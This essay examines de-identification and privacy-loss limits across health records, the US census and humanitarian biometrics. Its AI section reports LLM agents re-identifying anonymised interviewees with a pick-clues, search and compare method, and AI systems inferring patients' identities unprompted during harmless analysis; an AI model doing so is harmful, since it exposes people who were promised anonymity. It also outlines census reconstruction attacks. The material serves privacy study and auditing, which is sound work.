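Under the US federal Privacy Rule for health records, a hospital can de-identify data in two ways, after which the rule no longer protects the data. It can remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, exact dates and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code. Or it can ask an expert to determine that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leaves the expert to put a number on "very small", because a level of risk that is appropriate for one recipient may not be appropriate for another.

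The expert doesn't need a particular degree or qualification. The expert must document the analysis, and regulators can ask to see it, but nobody has to publish it. One expert could accept a re-identification risk of 0.05 and another 0.2 for the same file, and the patients would not know. However, experts can also apply a stricter standard as attacks improve, without waiting for an amendment to the rule. Some put an expiry date on their certifications for this reason, but a new certification affects only later releases, because nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

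The list of 18 details is easier to check, but it does not cover traits such as occupation. Even the listed details can sometimes be recovered. The rule replaces the first three digits of a ZIP code with 000 if 20,000 people or fewer live in the area they cover. El Emam and Malin point out that New Hampshire has only one such area, so anyone who knows that a patient lives in that state can work out the missing digits.

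### How few traits single people out

Coarser details single out far fewer people. HHS cites estimates that Latanya Sweeney's combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of the US population, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code are unique for about 0.04%.

But many files contain more than three traits. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of location records from 1.5 million mobile phone users. Four points, each giving a rough location and the hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) fitted a statistical model to census and survey data to estimate how often a match would be to the right person. They calculated that 15 demographic traits would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, even in a file that covers only a sample of the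 population.

These results are a problem for the 0.09 limit because the company decides which traits to count. If it counts all 15 and makes groups of 11, it has to blur the data so much that the data may be of little use. If it assumes that an attacker knows only three, it can leave the other 12 exact and still report a risk of 9%.

Practitioners reply that a record can be singled out without naming the person. HHS explains that an attacker also needs a list with names and some of the same traits, and a way to match that list to the health data. Such lists can be hard to get. In HHS's example, voter registers are free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. An attacker is very unlikely to have 15 accurate traits for everyone in a country.

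El Emam and colleagues also reviewed the known attacks in 2011. They found 14, which on average had identified about a quarter of the records. Only two of the 14 were on data that had been de-identified to existing standards. One of the two was on health data, and it identified 0.013% of the records. The Institute of Medicine appendix uses this review to answer Paul Ohm and others who doubt that de-identification can work.

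A rate of 0.013% is far below 9%, but it comes from a single attack, and people who re-identify patients for profit don't publish their results. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), Ohm also argued that seemingly anonymous data may become identifiable as other information accumulates. The review can't show whether this is true, because all its attacks took place before AI systems could search the web.

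### Re-identification with AI

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released anonymised interviews from a study of how 1,250 professionals use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI to match the research projects described in 24 of these interviews to published papers. *AgentDoxx* reports that this identified the people in 6 of the 24 interviews (25%).

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent full internet access and had it do work that would take a human investigator hours. *AgentDoxx* reports that they identified 9 of 33 scientists (27%) from the same set of interviews. For large collections of text, they built a three-step method. A language model picks out revealing details, a search finds people with similar details, and the model compares the best candidates to weed out false matches.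 Earlier attacks needed structured data, such as a table of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary text.

Both rates are almost three times the 9% limit, but the samples are small. Six out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 47%. Li also chose interviews that were likely to be easy to re-identify, and 6 people are only 0.5% of the 1,250. For a public release, though, the most exposed people are the ones who matter, because an attacker can also choose the easy cases.

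These results show a weakness in counting groups when the data are text. A company counts the people who share the traits on its list, but an AI system can use anything in the passage, such as a rare job or a bicycle accident. If each extra fact is true of half the remaining group, four are usually enough to single out one person among 11. The results don't show that a limit of 0.09 fails, because nobody had blurred the interviews to meet it.

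AI also makes it harder to estimate the chance that someone will try to re-identify patients. *AgentDoxx* cites work by Ko and colleagues (2026), who found that AI systems can infer identities during harmless analysis without being told to. A researcher who asks an AI model to summarise a patient's case might get the patient's name as well. A contract that forbids researchers to re-identify patients would do little to prevent this.

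Companies could use the same tools to test their files before publication. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), a healthcare provider simulates an attacker who uses a language model to extract clues from a patient's summary and rank the possible matches in a database. The test produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three names, the provider can withhold the summary or remove more detail. The provider can still require a minimum group size, but the group is now the people the attacker can't confidently rule out, rather than the people who share certain listed traits. The result depends on the simulated attacker, since a better model or a larger database might produce a shorter list.

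AI can also find names that a company meant to remove. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) is about patient identifiers in clinical notes that both de-identification software and the reference answers used to test it miss. If even one name is missed, the group calculation is irrelevant for that patient.

The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in May 2025, but its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) mentions no change to the 0.09 limit. In the earlier version, the agency had already told companies to keep up with new re-identification techniques when preparing future reports. That instruction does not protect patients in reports that are already online, because anyone can use each new AI model to try to identify them.

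### Uses that Europe bans whatever the risk

A limit on re-identification also does not prevent harm to people whom nobody identifies. In El Emam and Malin's example, all five men in the data who were born in 1967 had a blood test that doctors often order for people with symptoms of a heart attack. Anyone who knows that a man born in 1967 took part learns that he had the test without finding his record. Some techniques can hide such patterns, but EMA is reluctant to recommend them because they also limit what researchers can learn. An insurer that sees a high rate of cancer in one town could also raise premiums for everyone there, even if the chance of re-identifying anyone is zero.

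The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025, deals with some of this harm by banning uses. It sets up a system in which researchers, companies and public bodies can apply to reuse health data that hospitals and others hold. However low the chance of re-identification, they may not use the data to:

- make decisions that harm a person or group, if the effects are legal, social, economic or similarly significant
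- decide on job offers, refuse insurance or credit, or offer worse terms for them
- advertise or market anything
- develop harmful products, such as illegal drugs, tobacco, weapons or products designed to be addictive
- do anything that conflicts with ethical rules in national law

These bans, like the rule of medical confidentiality, apply at any level of risk, so the insurer could not defend its premiums by showing that every group had 11 or even 11,000 members. The regulation also forbids users to re-identify people, and generally requires them to work with individual records in a secure environment and take out only anonymous results. A user who breaks these rules or uses the data for a banned purpose can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

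Some of the bans are harder to apply than the one on advertising. A health ministry might use the data to decide which small maternity wards to close. The closures could harm families in some towns and give other families better care. Whether this counts as a harmful decision about a group is a matter of judgment, and the ban includes no rule for considering the benefits. The bans are also easier to enforce against the people who receive the data than against those who later read the results. If a university publishes cancer rates by town, an insurer can use them without applying for access.

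Most of the rules on reuse apply only from March 2029. They don't cover people who download anonymised trial reports from EMA's website, where the main protections are still the company's anonymisation and the terms of use.

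## Choosing the privacy loss of the 2020 US census

The 0.09 limit for health data applies to one file at a time, so a company can meet it for every file without considering what the files reveal together. For its 2020 census, the US Census Bureau adopted a measure of risk that can be added up across data releases. It then had to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for accurate statistics. Two economists, one of them the Bureau's chief scientist, had worked out a way to calculate the best trade-off.

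The Bureau has two legal duties that conflict. It must give the states detailed population counts for redrawing their voting districts, and it may not publish anything from which someone could identify a particular person's data. The second duty seems to set a fixed limit of zero risk, with no exception for useful statistics.

For the 2010 census, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Before making its tables, it exchanged the locations of some households, so a table might count a family in the wrong neighbourhood. It considered individual records risky and released only a 10% sample of them, with no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. It assumed that totals were safer, and published more than 150 billion statistics in tables, most of them about single census blocks, the smallest areas it maps.

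### Turning tables back into people

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Most of them worked or had worked for the Bureau, and John Abowd had led its change of method, so they had an interest in the result. But anyone can repeat the first stage with public data and the code they published.

In that stage they tried to recover individual records from 34 of the published sets of tables. For example, one table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, who is White. Another shows that the resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Anyone can combine the three tables into a complete record that the Bureau would not have released.

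Larger blocks require a computer. Software treats each published figure, such as "three women aged 55 to 59 live here", as an equation and searches for a set of individual records that satisfies all the equations. For one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits. It includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic, so a neighbour who knows his age can learn his race and ethnicity.

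In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are given in the tables' narrow groups. These blocks are mostly small and contain 97 million people, about a third of the population. Nationally, 92% of the reconstructed records matched a real census response from the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only 47% matched when exact age was required instead of age group.

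In the second stage, the team attached names to the reconstructed records. For each person in commercial databases from around 2010, which held names, addresses, sex and birth dates, they looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age. When they found one, they assumed the named person had the race and ethnicity in that record, and checked this against the person's real response. They then repeated both steps with the names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with perfect information.

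With the commercial data, they made 166 million matches, of which 68 million were correct. With perfect information, they made 268 million, of which 209 million were correct. Abowd had earlier presented similar results in court, with about 180 million correct matches in the worst case. According to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post by Jessica Hullman, he called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

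### How many matches are luck

Ruggles and David Van Riper, both at the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. Many Americans live among people of their own race, so someone who knows only the make-up of a block can often guess a resident's race correctly. They concluded that most of the Bureau's matches were no better than chance. Francis made a related argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* by guessing that everybody belonged to the majority group in their block. He did not consider this an attack, because people are supposed to be able to draw such conclusions from a census.

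Abowd and colleagues later added two controls of this kind. One guesses the block's most common race and ethnicity for everybody. The other guesses at random, in proportion to each race and ethnicity's share of the block's population.

| Method | Correct with commercial data | Correct with perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Most common group in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
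| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% |

The critics were right about the totals. Guessing the most common group does better than the reconstruction when the attacker has commercial data, and almost as well when the attacker has perfect information. The 209 million correct matches are therefore weak evidence of how much the census exposed people.

The Bureau answers that the totals measure the wrong thing. A person's privacy suffers only if a stranger can learn more about her because she answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, for example, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020. A stranger can guess that a woman who lives there is White, and would guess the same if she had never filled in the form.

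The team looked at people whose race and ethnicity are hard to guess. The 3.4 million people it chose differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block where only one set of records fits the published statistics. With perfect information, the attack attempted to match 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common group was right 2.5% of the time, and random guessing 20%.

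That answers the objection about chance for these people. It also answers much of Muralidhar's (2022) objection, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving the records different identities. Only one reconstruction fits for 97 million people, and any two reconstructions of the whole country can differ in at most 20% of records.

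This figure is still much less alarming than 209 million. With the commercial data an attacker could have bought in 2010, the attack correctly identified the race and ethnicity of about 560,000 people in this most exposed group, or 0.2% of the population. For a wider group of 24 million people, who differed from most of their neighbours in blocks of under 100 residents, the attack was right more than half the time, at least 33 percentage points better than random guessing.

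Many people would not mind a stranger knowing their race, but Abowd and colleagues argue that a larger attack, which they did not try, could use other tables to reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. Ruggles doubts that anybody would bother, because an attacker who found that most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up. That is a fair point about exact ages, but an attacker can use the public tables to work out which blocks have only one solution and concentrate on those.

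### Adding noise

The Bureau concluded that swapping could not protect the 2020 census and turned to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had defined in 2006. It is a promise about how a computer program produces statistics. The program adds random numbers, called noise, so that nobody can tell from the results whether any one person's data went in. The Greek letter ε (epsilon), called the privacy loss, states how strong the promise is. For any person and any possible result:

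chance of the result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without them

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Since *e* is about 2.718, at ε = 1 one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of a result by at most about 2.7. At ε = 0 one person's data make no difference, but then the statistics contain no information about anybody.

Suppose a block has ten residents, and one of them is Asian. The true count of Asian residents is 1, but it would be 0 if she had not answered. The program adds noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative and averages 1 ÷ ε people in size. At ε = 1, the chance that it publishes a figure of 1 or more is 50% with her answer and 18% without it. The first chance is 2.7 times the second, which is the maximum allowed at this ε. Someone who sees a 1 has some evidence that an Asian resident lives on the block, but can't be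 sure.

For the redistricting file, which the states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 19.61:

e^19.61 ≈ 328 million

If the Bureau used all of this privacy loss on the one count, the noise would be too small to hide her answer. The published figure would be almost exactly 1 with her answer, and the chance of seeing a 1 without it would fall to about 1.5 in a billion.

### A worst case, not a forecast

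The 328 million is a ceiling, so it does not mean that an attacker becomes 328 million times more certain about anyone. The ceiling holds for every person and every possible result, even if the attacker already knows everything about everybody else. How much an attacker learns in practice depends on the data, the published figures and whatever other information is available.

Privacy losses also add up, so 19.61 is the total for the whole file, and each statistic gets only a part. If a program divided it equally among 20 counts, each would have an ε of about 0.98 and could shift the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The odds could shift by a factor of 328 million only if all 20 counts depended on the same fact about the same person and all came out in the most revealing way.

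Abowd and colleagues also ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data, using the settings that the Bureau approved in October 2022 for a later, more detailed set of tables, and repeated their attack. For the most exposed group, an attacker with perfect information was right 22% of the time, about as often as with random guessing. When they instead swapped 5% of households, the attacker was right 97% of the time, and when they swapped half, 78%. A system with a very large ε can therefore still protect well against a known attack.

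A privacy loss of ε = 19.61 gives much less protection than ε = 1 against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and protection against such attacks is the main reason to prefer differential privacy to older methods. At ε = 1, someone who puts the chance of a fact about a neighbour at 10% could raise it to at most 23%, whatever computers or other data they may have in future. At ε = 19.61, the guarantee would allow someone who started at one in a million to become 99.7% sure. The guarantee still holds, but it rules out almost nothing, so people have to rely on evidence about particular attacks.

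Even so, an agency can add up ε as it would a radiation dose, and each new table from the same records adds to the privacy loss. The ε of 19.61 covers only the redistricting file, so the total for the whole census is higher.

### The best point on a curve

Differential privacy measures privacy loss but does not provide a way to choose how much to allow. In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Abowd and Schmutte proposed choosing the amount the way economists decide how much of any public good to provide.

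The analysis starts with a curve that gives the best accuracy the agency's method can produce at each level of privacy loss, ε. Useful statistics require some privacy loss, and perfect accuracy would require infinite loss. Each extra unit of ε adds less accuracy than the one before.

The public's preferences then determine the best point on the curve, where a little more privacy loss would bring just the gain in accuracy that people would want in return. The agency should publish more accurate figures if people would accept a smaller gain, and add noise if they would want a larger one. Everybody gets the same statistics and the same ε, so the agency can't give more accuracy to those who want it and more privacy to the rest. It has to add up everyone's utility, which requires comparing one person's loss with another's gain.

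Abowd and Schmutte work this out for Title I, a federal programme that gives money to school districts according to their number of disadvantaged pupils. They assume that the Census Bureau publishes a noisy count for each of about 13,000 districts. Noise protects the children but sends some money to the wrong places. They measure accuracy by squared errors, so one error of ten pupils counts as much as 100 errors of one pupil. The gain in accuracy from a little more ε is then:

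4 × 13,000 ÷ ε³ = 52,000 ÷ ε³

The other side of the balance needs a price for privacy. They take $1,400, roughly what the US Department of Justice estimated that identity theft costs a victim who loses money, and apply it to all 46 million schoolchildren for each unit of ε. They divide by 20 million, the average of each district's squared spending per pupil, which converts errors in pupils into misallocated money:

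46 million × 1,400 ÷ 20 million = 3,220

The two sides are equal when ε is about 2.5. The table shows their result next to two alternatives.

| ε | Reason for choosing it | Largest change in odds | Typical error in a district's funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Privacy advocates usually recommend less than 1 | 1.1 times | $63,000 |
| 2.52 | Privacy and accuracy get equal weight | 12 times | $2,509 |
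| 4.74 | Accuracy gets between six and seven times the weight, because bad allocation affects everyone | 114 times | $1,334 |

At a privacy loss of 2.52, the typical error is about half a pupil per district, or 70 cents for each child. At 0.1, it is about $18 for each child, enough for seven days of school lunches. Privacy as strong as the advocates want would therefore be expensive, but not ruinous.

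### How much the answer depends on the prices

Because ε is cubed in the calculation, an error in the assumed value of privacy changes the best ε fairly little. If privacy is worth a tenth as much as Abowd and Schmutte assume, the best ε rises from 2.52 to 5.4. But the largest change in odds grows exponentially with ε, so it rises from a factor of 12 to over 200. Whether the answer is stable therefore depends on whether it is judged by ε or by the change in odds.

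The $1,400 is a weak basis for the price. In their model, the price should reflect the harm a person can expect without publication, which then makes that harm more likely. Using the full cost of identity theft amounts to assuming that every child will suffer it. If the chance were 5%, the price would be $70 and the best ε about 6.8. On the other hand, a count of disadvantaged pupils could also lead to harms such as stigma, which have no market price.

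The best ε also depends on the units. In the example, privacy loss is in dollars and misallocation is in squared dollars, and "equal weight" means that one of each counts the same. If the analyst worked in cents, the price of privacy would be 100 times larger and the squared spending 10,000 times larger, so the best ε would be 11.7 instead of 2.52, although no facts or preferences had changed. Equal weight therefore isn't a neutral choice, and somebody has to decide how many dollars of privacy loss to accept to avoid a misallocation of a given size.

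Abowd and Schmutte present the example as an illustration. They say there is virtually no evidence on the social value of public statistics, and that researchers know little about what people would pay to avoid the kind of disclosure that tables cause. An agency can't yet use their model to choose ε. The model is more useful for working out what the agency must believe about the value of statistics and the value of privacy to defend a choice it has already made.

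### How the Bureau reached 19.61

The Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. People who use census data soon objected. *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* (Ruggles 2018), a report by a University of Minnesota task force, argued that the reconstruction attack was not very effective and that the new system was unnecessary.

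Starting in 2019, the Bureau released test files made by running the new system on the 2010 census. Users could compare these files with the tables they already had, and many feared that the 2020 figures would be too inaccurate to use. As the complaints continued, the Bureau raised ε.

| Stage | ε | Largest change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test files of 2020 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test file of April 2021 | 12.2 | about 199,000 times |
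| Final redistricting file, decided in June 2021 | 19.61 | about 328 million times |

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, made up of senior Bureau officials, made the final choice. The Bureau worked from an accuracy target. In any area with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group was to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. The Bureau then adjusted the system to meet the needs of redistricting and accepted the resulting privacy loss. The committee did not look for the point at which the public's marginal values of privacy and accuracy balance.

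In effect, the Bureau set a fixed limit on inaccuracy but none on privacy loss. The limit on inaccuracy set a minimum usefulness for the data, which Norway's health institute never did for its contact-tracing app, and anyone could use the test files to check whether the data met it. But with no ceiling on ε, each successful complaint about accuracy could only raise it. People who wanted accurate data for a particular town could show an error in a test file, but hardly anyone could identify a person whom a smaller ε would have protected.

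Alabama's Republican officials sued the Bureau in March 2021 to stop the system altogether, arguing among other things that the state was entitled to figures without deliberate errors. A federal court refused in June to block the new method, and the state later dropped the case. States across the country drew their voting districts with the noisy data. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals, which decide how many seats each state gets in Congress.

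### Voting districts and small places

Noise matters less in figures that cover more people. Suppose each block has 20 residents and a typical error of 4 people, or 20%. A district of 400 such blocks has 8,000 residents. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the district is 4 × √400 = 80 people, or 1%. The Bureau's system has a smaller error because it also measures larger areas directly and adjusts the block figures to match.

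Errors that are mostly in one direction don't cancel out when counts are added together. Suppose 1,000 blocks have no Asian residents, and the Bureau adds noise to each count at ε = 1. About half of the results are negative, so the Bureau raises them to zero. The positive errors remain, so the blocks together appear to have about 500 Asian residents. If the county's total is fixed, the Bureau has to subtract those 500 from the counts for blocks where Asian people do live. The actual method is more complex, but it also has to avoid negative populations.

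Kenny and colleagues studied the April 2021 test files with computer simulations of redistricting and found errors that depended on an area's racial and political make-up. They concluded that the data were not good enough for drawing districts of equal population. They could also predict voters' race from names and addresses as accurately with the noisy data as with the original tables, which seemed to show that the noise reduced accuracy without protecting anyone.

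Abowd and colleagues reply that the second finding makes the same mistake as the guessing critics, because predicting race from a name and a neighbourhood doesn't depend on the person's own census form. They answer the first finding with two studies. Christ and colleagues (2022) found that differential privacy could be about as good as swapping for redistricting and protect confidentiality better, and that swapping put a disproportionate privacy burden on minorities. Wright and Irimata (2021), working on the Bureau's side, found the final redistricting file fit for drawing districts and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The files that Kenny and colleagues tested also had an ε of at most 12.2. The Bureau made the final data more accurate by raising ε to 19.61, partly in response to critics like them.

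The results for single blocks are much worse. Abowd and colleagues measured how many records in the protected files still agreed with a real response from the same block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

| People in the block | 2010 method (swapping) | 2020 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 9 | 74% | 8% |
| 10 to 49 | 94% | 18% |
| 100 to 249 | 98% | 39% |
| 500 to 999 | 99% | 64% |
| 1,000 or more | 99% | 77% |

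This is a strict test, since a record counts as wrong even if only the age group is wrong, and the block's total population may be much closer to the true figure. But in the smallest blocks the detailed description is mostly wrong. The Bureau advises people to combine blocks, which helps someone drawing a congressional district but not someone planning for a village of 60 residents, who has no other blocks to combine.

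This cost and the benefit fall partly on the same people. People who differ from their neighbours in a small block are the easiest to expose, and their communities are also the first to disappear from the statistics. Choosing a single ε for the country doesn't resolve this conflict, because ε fixes the total privacy loss but not how accurate each table should be. The Bureau had to divide the total among areas and tables, and each division favoured some data users over others.

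### Banning noise before the 2030 census

The next census will probably not use this method. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order called *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. It forbids adding noise to any new statistical product. The preferred protection is "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort.

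According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers swapping and most synthetic data as well as differential privacy, so it also rules out the method used in 2010. It does not change statistics the Bureau has already published. The official reason is public trust. A department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had cast doubt on the department's figures, but gave NPR no examples when asked, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

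Bureau leaders answered questions about the order at a statistics conference in August. They said that how much disclosure risk to accept has always been a policy decision, and that accuracy now has priority (Jarosz, Lee and Dick 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). Several people in the audience accepted that policymakers should set priorities but objected that the order also dictates the technique, which they thought experts should choose. The objection is a good one, because a government that wanted more accurate data could have raised ε or published a stricter accuracy target. The order instead bans a type of method at every level of risk, even where noise would give more accurate local figures than coarsening for the same protection.

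Coarse figures can also reveal information about individuals. If one table shows 412 people in a school district and another shows 411 in the part of it inside the town, one person lives in the rest of the district, and other tables may describe that person. Withholding figures doesn't always protect people either. Abowd and Schmutte point to county employment tables where an agency had left out sensitive cells, but researchers could fill them in very precisely from other figures. The Bureau can prevent this by publishing much less. Its leaders said that its reading of the confidentiality law has not changed and that the law forbids publishing tables from which someone could reconstruct the records.

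The order will probably make the 2030 redistricting file less detailed. The last file without noise or swapping, for 1980, had less information on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would reduce the detail "drastically" and that most mapmakers would find the result unusable. He led the system that the order abolished, so he is hardly neutral, but the 1980 file supports his view. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, also think the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

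Accounts of the August session differ on how much data will disappear. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports, based on attendees' notes, that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that no products are being discontinued. Both could be partly right, because a product can continue with many of its tables missing. Two days after the session, the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey.

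The old method has also been challenged in court. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group has filed again, this time against another of the Bureau's statistical techniques.

The administration has also proposed removing the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census, and leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked planning documents give the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions. Dropping them would protect people from the attack of Abowd and colleagues, which revealed only race and ethnicity, but it would also remove the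 figures that courts and states use to check whether voting districts treat minorities fairly. By November, researchers and census advocates were objecting to the proposed changes, according to Federal News Network's *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* (2026).

The Bureau plans to release a test file in mid-2027 that will include simulated records, which contain no confidential data, so outsiders can compare the protected tables with the true values. Users of the earlier test files could compare them only with the 2010 tables, which swapping had already altered. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but the Bureau had planned to protect that census with noise and has already had to change its research.

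## Biometric registration of aid recipients

In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps people caught up in wars, ruled out keeping a database of its aid recipients' biometrics, which are data that identify people by their bodies, such as fingerprints, faces or irises. It did so even though such a database could stop some recipients from claiming aid twice.

In November 2020 the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) had nearly 64 million people on its register, often with their biometrics, and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had about 9 million biometric profiles. These figures come from *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (Tsui, Perosa and Singler, 2023), a review for The Engine Room, a non-profit that studies how organisations use data.

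### Checking one person or searching everybody

An aid agency can use a fingerprint in two ways. When a refugee collects food, an aid worker can compare the print with that refugee's print on record, which stops anyone else from using the same card. When someone new registers, the agency can compare their print with everyone's to check whether they have already registered under another name. Finding duplicates typically requires a central database, according to the trade news site Biometric Update.

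Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a computer can only judge whether they are similar enough. ICRC (2021) gives the example of a system that treats a 95% similarity as a match. Such a system makes mistakes, and they matter much more in a search. Suppose it wrongly matches two people once in 10 million comparisons. A check against one card almost never goes wrong in this way, but a search through a million prints has this chance of wrongly flagging an honest newcomer:

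1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Systems that combine several fingers with both irises can make far fewer mistakes, but the risk still grows with the database.

Staff at the UN agencies argue that biometrics reduce duplicates and identity theft, and speed up registration and distribution. Many refugees have no papers, so a fingerprint may be the easiest way for them to prove who they are. Agencies also hand out more cash than they used to, and rules against money laundering require them and their banks to know who receives it.

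These claims are plausible, but Tsui and colleagues found limited evidence of a clear benefit. According to Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*, an earlier study by The Engine Room for the charity Oxfam found that agencies generally hadn't measured the fraud they wanted to prevent.

Whether a biometric system is worth having can depend on the missing figure, the share of claims that are duplicates. Suppose an agency gives 100,000 people food worth $200 a year each, and a biometric system would cost $300,000 a year. If 5% of claims are duplicates and the system stops them all, it saves $1 million, or $700,000 after its cost. If only 1% are duplicates, it saves $200,000, which is $100,000 less than it costs.

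Biometrics can also keep people from getting aid. Kondakhchyan notes in *Questioning the use of biometric technology in humanitarian response* that samples can be harder to take from people with darker skin, disabilities or hands worn by manual labour. In Jordan, refugees collect cash aid by looking into an iris scanner. Tsui and colleagues cite research showing that relatives can't collect the money for someone who is ill, though they could with a bank card.

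### The suspension of food aid in Yemen

In Yemen, WFP wanted biometric registration because people were diverting food from the hungriest. It complained that some leaders of the Houthi movement, which controlled the capital, Sana'a, had blocked convoys, interfered with distributions and obstructed the agency's selection of recipients. WFP told its board that it would consider a wider suspension of general food aid if the authorities rejected biometric registration.

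WFP announced a partial suspension of aid on 20 June 2019, after long negotiations failed. It withheld that month's food from 850,000 people in Sana'a city, while expanding its nutrition programmes there. WFP called the decision a last resort in *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*.

Whether the suspension could save more food than it withheld depends on how much was being diverted. Suppose officials and traders diverted 10% of the rations, and biometrics would have stopped half of that. The system would then save 42,500 rations a month in the city, and would take 20 months to make up for the month of rations that WFP withheld. If they diverted 40%, it would take five months. WFP could give the withheld food to people elsewhere, and the suspension also put pressure on the authorities to stop their other interference. But none of this would undo the harm to families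 in Sana'a who missed a month's food.

Tsui and colleagues describe the dispute as one over who would control the biometric data. If that was the real obstacle, a system without a central database might have avoided it, but would not have found people who registered twice. Anybody who profited from the diversion would presumably have resisted any system that worked.

### How Rohingya refugees' data reached Myanmar

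The authorities in Bangladesh accepted biometric registration, but problems arose later. More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, had fled there from persecution in Myanmar. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them, collecting fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of their families and home villages. The refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get aid.

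Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the Bangladeshi government had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. From 2019 the lists included data from the joint registration, such as images of thumbprints. Myanmar agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said that nobody had mentioned sharing data with Myanmar when they registered. One noticed on his way home that a box on his receipt, in English, recorded his consent to the sharing, although nobody had asked him. The exception said that he was asked but "could not say no" because he needed the card. Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and went into hiding in other camps.

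These interviews show that the process failed some people, but not how many. Myanmar had cleared about 5% of the people on the lists but 21 of the 24 interviewees, so the interviewees were not typical. By the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to return. The harm so far was that people were afraid and fled their homes, but they risked much worse, since Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s.

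UNHCR already had a rule against sharing information about individual cases with the country a refugee has fled, and a policy of carrying out an impact assessment before agreeing to transfer data. It told Human Rights Watch that it had not done a "full-fledged" impact assessment, but had made several risk assessments that balanced the risks against the benefits of upholding refugees' right to return. Human Rights Watch objected that these did not seem to take the earlier forced returns into account, and weighing benefits against risks can't protect people from a risk that is left out.

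### The refugee agency's reply

UNHCR denied wrongdoing in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It said that staff had asked each family separately about aid and about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled them in their own languages and confirmed their consent at least twice. It also said that families who refused to share data with Myanmar still received the same services.

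The accounts conflict, and knowing how many people refused would help to settle the matter. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed, but did not give the number of refusals. If almost nobody refused to have their details shared with the government they had fled, many probably hadn't understood the question or hadn't felt free to say no.

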